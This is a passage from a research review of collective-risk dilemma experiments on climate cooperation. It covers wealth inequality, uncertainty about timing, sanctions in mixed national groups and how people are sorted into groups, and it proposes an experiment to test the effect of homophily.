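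Players in this experiment received their starting money based on their score on a task, on luck, or on one of the two without knowing which. Between 75% and 90% of groups succeeded, and the conditions did not differ significantly. Before playing, people said on average that a fair contribution was 37.5% of a rich player's money and 40.4% of a poor player's. The target required 50% overall, so groups succeeded only when some people gave more than most considered fair.

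The poor players in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment may have given less because they had become poor when the computer contributed their money to the shared account. The rich had given nothing during that time, so the poor could reasonably feel that it was the rich players' turn.

### Why unequal groups are not the same as mixed groups

Separating rich from poor would create some groups of rich people and others of poor people, not groups in which everyone has €40. These results therefore don't show how mixed groups compare with separated ones.

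In Waichman and colleagues' experiment, half of each unequal group had €48 and the other half had €32. The table shows what would follow if these players were sorted into groups by wealth and the target stayed at €120, so that members still had to give an average of €20 each. It also shows what would follow if players were sorted by how much they stood to lose.

| Group of six | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody gives |
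|---|---|---|
| All rich (€48) | €28 | €24 |
| All poor (€32) | €12 | €16 |
| All facing a 90% loss (€40) | €20 | €16 |
| All facing a 60% loss (€40) | €20 | €24 |

Sorting would leave half of the groups with a financial reason to reach the target and half without one. In a mixed group, players who give half of their wealth expect to keep the same amount as if nobody gave. Sorting the Barcelona players would have been even harsher, because six people with €20 each could reach the €120 target only by giving everything.

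This problem comes from giving rich and poor groups the same target. If each group's target were half of its wealth, sorting by wealth would not change anyone's incentives. Researchers who test separation therefore have to decide whether poor groups face the same target as rich ones, and that decision could determine the result.

### Uncertainty about time

People may also have to act without knowing how long they have. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, ran the original game at a risk of 90%. Some groups knew that it would last ten rounds, while the others knew only that it would last ten on average. For these others, the game could end after any round from the eighth onwards with a probability of one third each time (low uncertainty), or from the sixth onwards with a probability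 of one fifth (high uncertainty).

Uncertainty about the game's length made people give earlier. Eight of the 12 groups that knew the length reached the target, on average only in the last round, while successful groups in both uncertain conditions reached it by about round eight. But giving earlier did not raise the success rate. Compared with groups that knew the length, the rate was about the same under low uncertainty and lower under high uncertainty.

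Contributions also polarised, with fewer people giving exactly half of their money and more giving above or below that amount. In groups that succeeded under uncertainty, people gave more after the rest of their group had given more. This reciprocity was weaker or absent in groups that failed.

This suggests that sorting people by generosity could either help or hurt, though the experiment tested neither possibility. Generous people who share a group could encourage one another through reciprocity. But if successful groups rely on some members giving more than half to make up for others, sorting would take those members away from the groups that need them.

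The simulations in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) also favour early action when losses can come at any time or more than once. Rich and poor players in this model copy only their own class, which is complete homophily in learning. The simulations cannot show the effect of homophily because they include no version in which the classes copy each other.

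Other experiments change what players know about the target, as in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, or let them experience damage during the game. According to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*, even repeated damage did not reliably strengthen cooperation. All of these experiments vary wealth, exposure to loss, information or timing, but none tests the effect of grouping people with similar habits or of changing whose behavior they can see.

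### The closest existing tests

A search of the literature found no experiment that directly varies homophily while groups face a collective risk. The closest is *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change* (Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues, 2022), which compared groups from one country with groups that were half German and half Russian.

The experiment had 128 groups of six students, who played for ten rounds. A group was completely safe once it had contributed 2,100 tokens. Unlike in the original game, each token contributed below that target also lowered the risk slightly. If disaster occurred, everyone in the group lost 75% of what they had kept. A purely self-interested player would contribute nothing, while a group that wanted the highest average earnings would accept a 31% risk of disaster.

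In half of the groups, players could also spend tokens to reduce others' earnings. Of these groups, 86% lowered the risk to below 31%, compared with 34% of the groups without this option.

Without sanctions, mixed groups cooperated about as much as groups from a single country. With sanctions, all-German groups cooperated more than all-Russian ones, and mixed groups reached roughly the German level. Mixing therefore raised cooperation overall, because Russians cooperated more without a matching decline among Germans. Telling players that the others were foreign made no significant difference, so they were probably responding to one another's behaviour rather than to national stereotypes.

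This is the best experimental evidence that separation can weaken action against a shared risk. But the improvement depended on sanctions, which the models of rich and poor countries leave out. Participants also learned from the same people they played with, so the experiment can't show whether playing together or learning from each other mattered. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another collective-risk experiment, in which communication improved outcomes even in culturally mixed groups.

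Yam, Ng and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of subgroup homogeneity of efficacy on contribution*, came closer to isolating the effect of sorting, but their experiment had no collective risk. In it, 336 students made phone straps in teams of twelve. Half of each team had more time and easier materials. Each person could sell a strap privately for HK$5 or give it to the team, which earned HK$15 for it and split the money equally, so the contributor got back only HK$1.25.

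The researchers divided each team into subgroups of three, either sorted by productivity or mixed. Everyone still shared the same team income, so the arrangements differed only in who was grouped with whom. Contributions were similar in both because two effects cancelled out. Productive people felt more important when grouped with less productive ones, which made them give more, but they also expected less from the rest of their subgroup, which made them give less. Both effects were reversed for less productive people.

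Battiston, Gamba and Harrison's *My Poor(er) Friend* likewise kept the overall distribution of wealth fixed and varied whether people played with a partner of equal or different wealth. Its game had no collective risk either.

### A test that would separate the three views

A better test would separately vary whom people play with and whom they learn from. Researchers could divide the 30 people in each session into two labelled classes, ten willing and 20 reluctant, based on their contributions in an earlier game.

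In each round, people form new groups of six. Everyone starts with 100 points and can contribute 10. If fewer than three people in a group contribute, all its members face a 20% risk of losing everything. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* is a practical template because its participants played a complete game in a new random group every day for 28 days.

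The test would vary three things:

- The researchers form groups at random, or put people together who gave similar amounts in the previous round.
- After each round, people see what several others gave and earned, either from their own class only or from both classes.
- In the first round, 80% of the willing class contribute, along with either 5% or 50% of the reluctant class. Overall, 30% or 60% of people therefore contribute at the start.

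People should learn whether their own group succeeded but not what each member gave. Otherwise, members of different classes would learn from each other whenever they shared a group, as they would in the original experiment.

Contributing would lower a person's expected earnings in random groups, no matter how many others contributed. In perfectly sorted groups, contributors would keep 90 points and the rest would keep 80 on average. The three views then lead to different predictions.

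| View | Effect of sorting the groups | Effect of seeing both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering protects cooperators | Contributions last in sorted groups and decline in random ones | Little lasting difference |
| Separation undermines joint action | Little difference | The reluctant class gives more, from either start |
| A separated group can act when the rest will not | Little difference | The willing class gives less from the low start, but not from the high start |

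The low start matters most, because contact between the classes could then either persuade the reluctant people or discourage the willing ones. More than one view could be right, since sorting and learning could both have an effect.

Researchers should compare contributions as well as success rates, because sorting affects success even if nobody changes their behaviour. From the low start, sorted groups would succeed more often than random ones (40% against about 24%), but from the high start they would succeed less often (60% against about 85%).

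Two additions would bring the test closer to the models. In one, the willing class would also be richer, to check whether contact helps only because people copy the rich. In the other, all 30 people would share a single target of eight contributors. The willing class could then protect everyone by itself, but only if its members kept contributing.

Ten sessions for each of the eight combinations would require 2,400 people, fewer than took part in Melamed and colleagues' experiment on changing networks. Because people in a session influence one another, each session would count as only one observation, so even a test of this size could miss moderate effects.

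### What climate clubs and other small coalitions can show

Countries sometimes form coalitions of the willing, which might offer a natural test of clustering. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs", in which countries with ambitious policies would use trade sanctions to give others a reason to join. Grimalda and colleagues note that the Paris Agreement is not such a club because it has no formal sanctions, but that trade agreements increasingly include climate provisions.

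If a club succeeded, the cause could be the sanctions, the grouping of willing countries, or both. Tariffs give members a benefit that outsiders don't receive, so the club's success would not show that clustering is enough. It also would not show that isolation helps a group to act, because members remain in close contact with outsiders and put pressure on them.

Sanctions may also backfire. Hagen and Schneider (2021) concluded that trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*.

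Selection also makes real coalitions hard to interpret. The countries that join probably already wanted to act, so they could cut emissions more than other countries even if membership had no effect. Comparing each country's efforts before and after it joined would help, but a change of government could lead a country both to join and to do more.

Small coalitions also face a limit that the groups in most of these experiments do not. A group of six that collects €120 is safe whatever other groups do. A coalition responsible for 40% of global emissions can cut the total by at most 40% through its own reductions, and by less if outsiders respond by emitting more.

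People may also hesitate to act when they think others will not. *The social dilemma of climate policy* describes a survey of 604 people in Germany and the United States. Even those who worried about climate change were reluctant to support climate policies at home if they believed that people in the other country opposed such policies. This suggests that a willing group might do more if it knew less about others' reluctance. But people may also assume that those abroad share their views, so the survey does not establish that beliefs about others caused the reluctance.

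In a collective-risk game designed by the same researchers, two groups each have their own target. Under a local policy, contributions help only the contributor's group. Under a global policy, they help both groups and do more good in total, but less for the contributor's own group. Each group can vote on which policy to adopt. In the initial data, many participants were willing to support the global policy, even though their own group could reach its target with smaller contributions under the local one.
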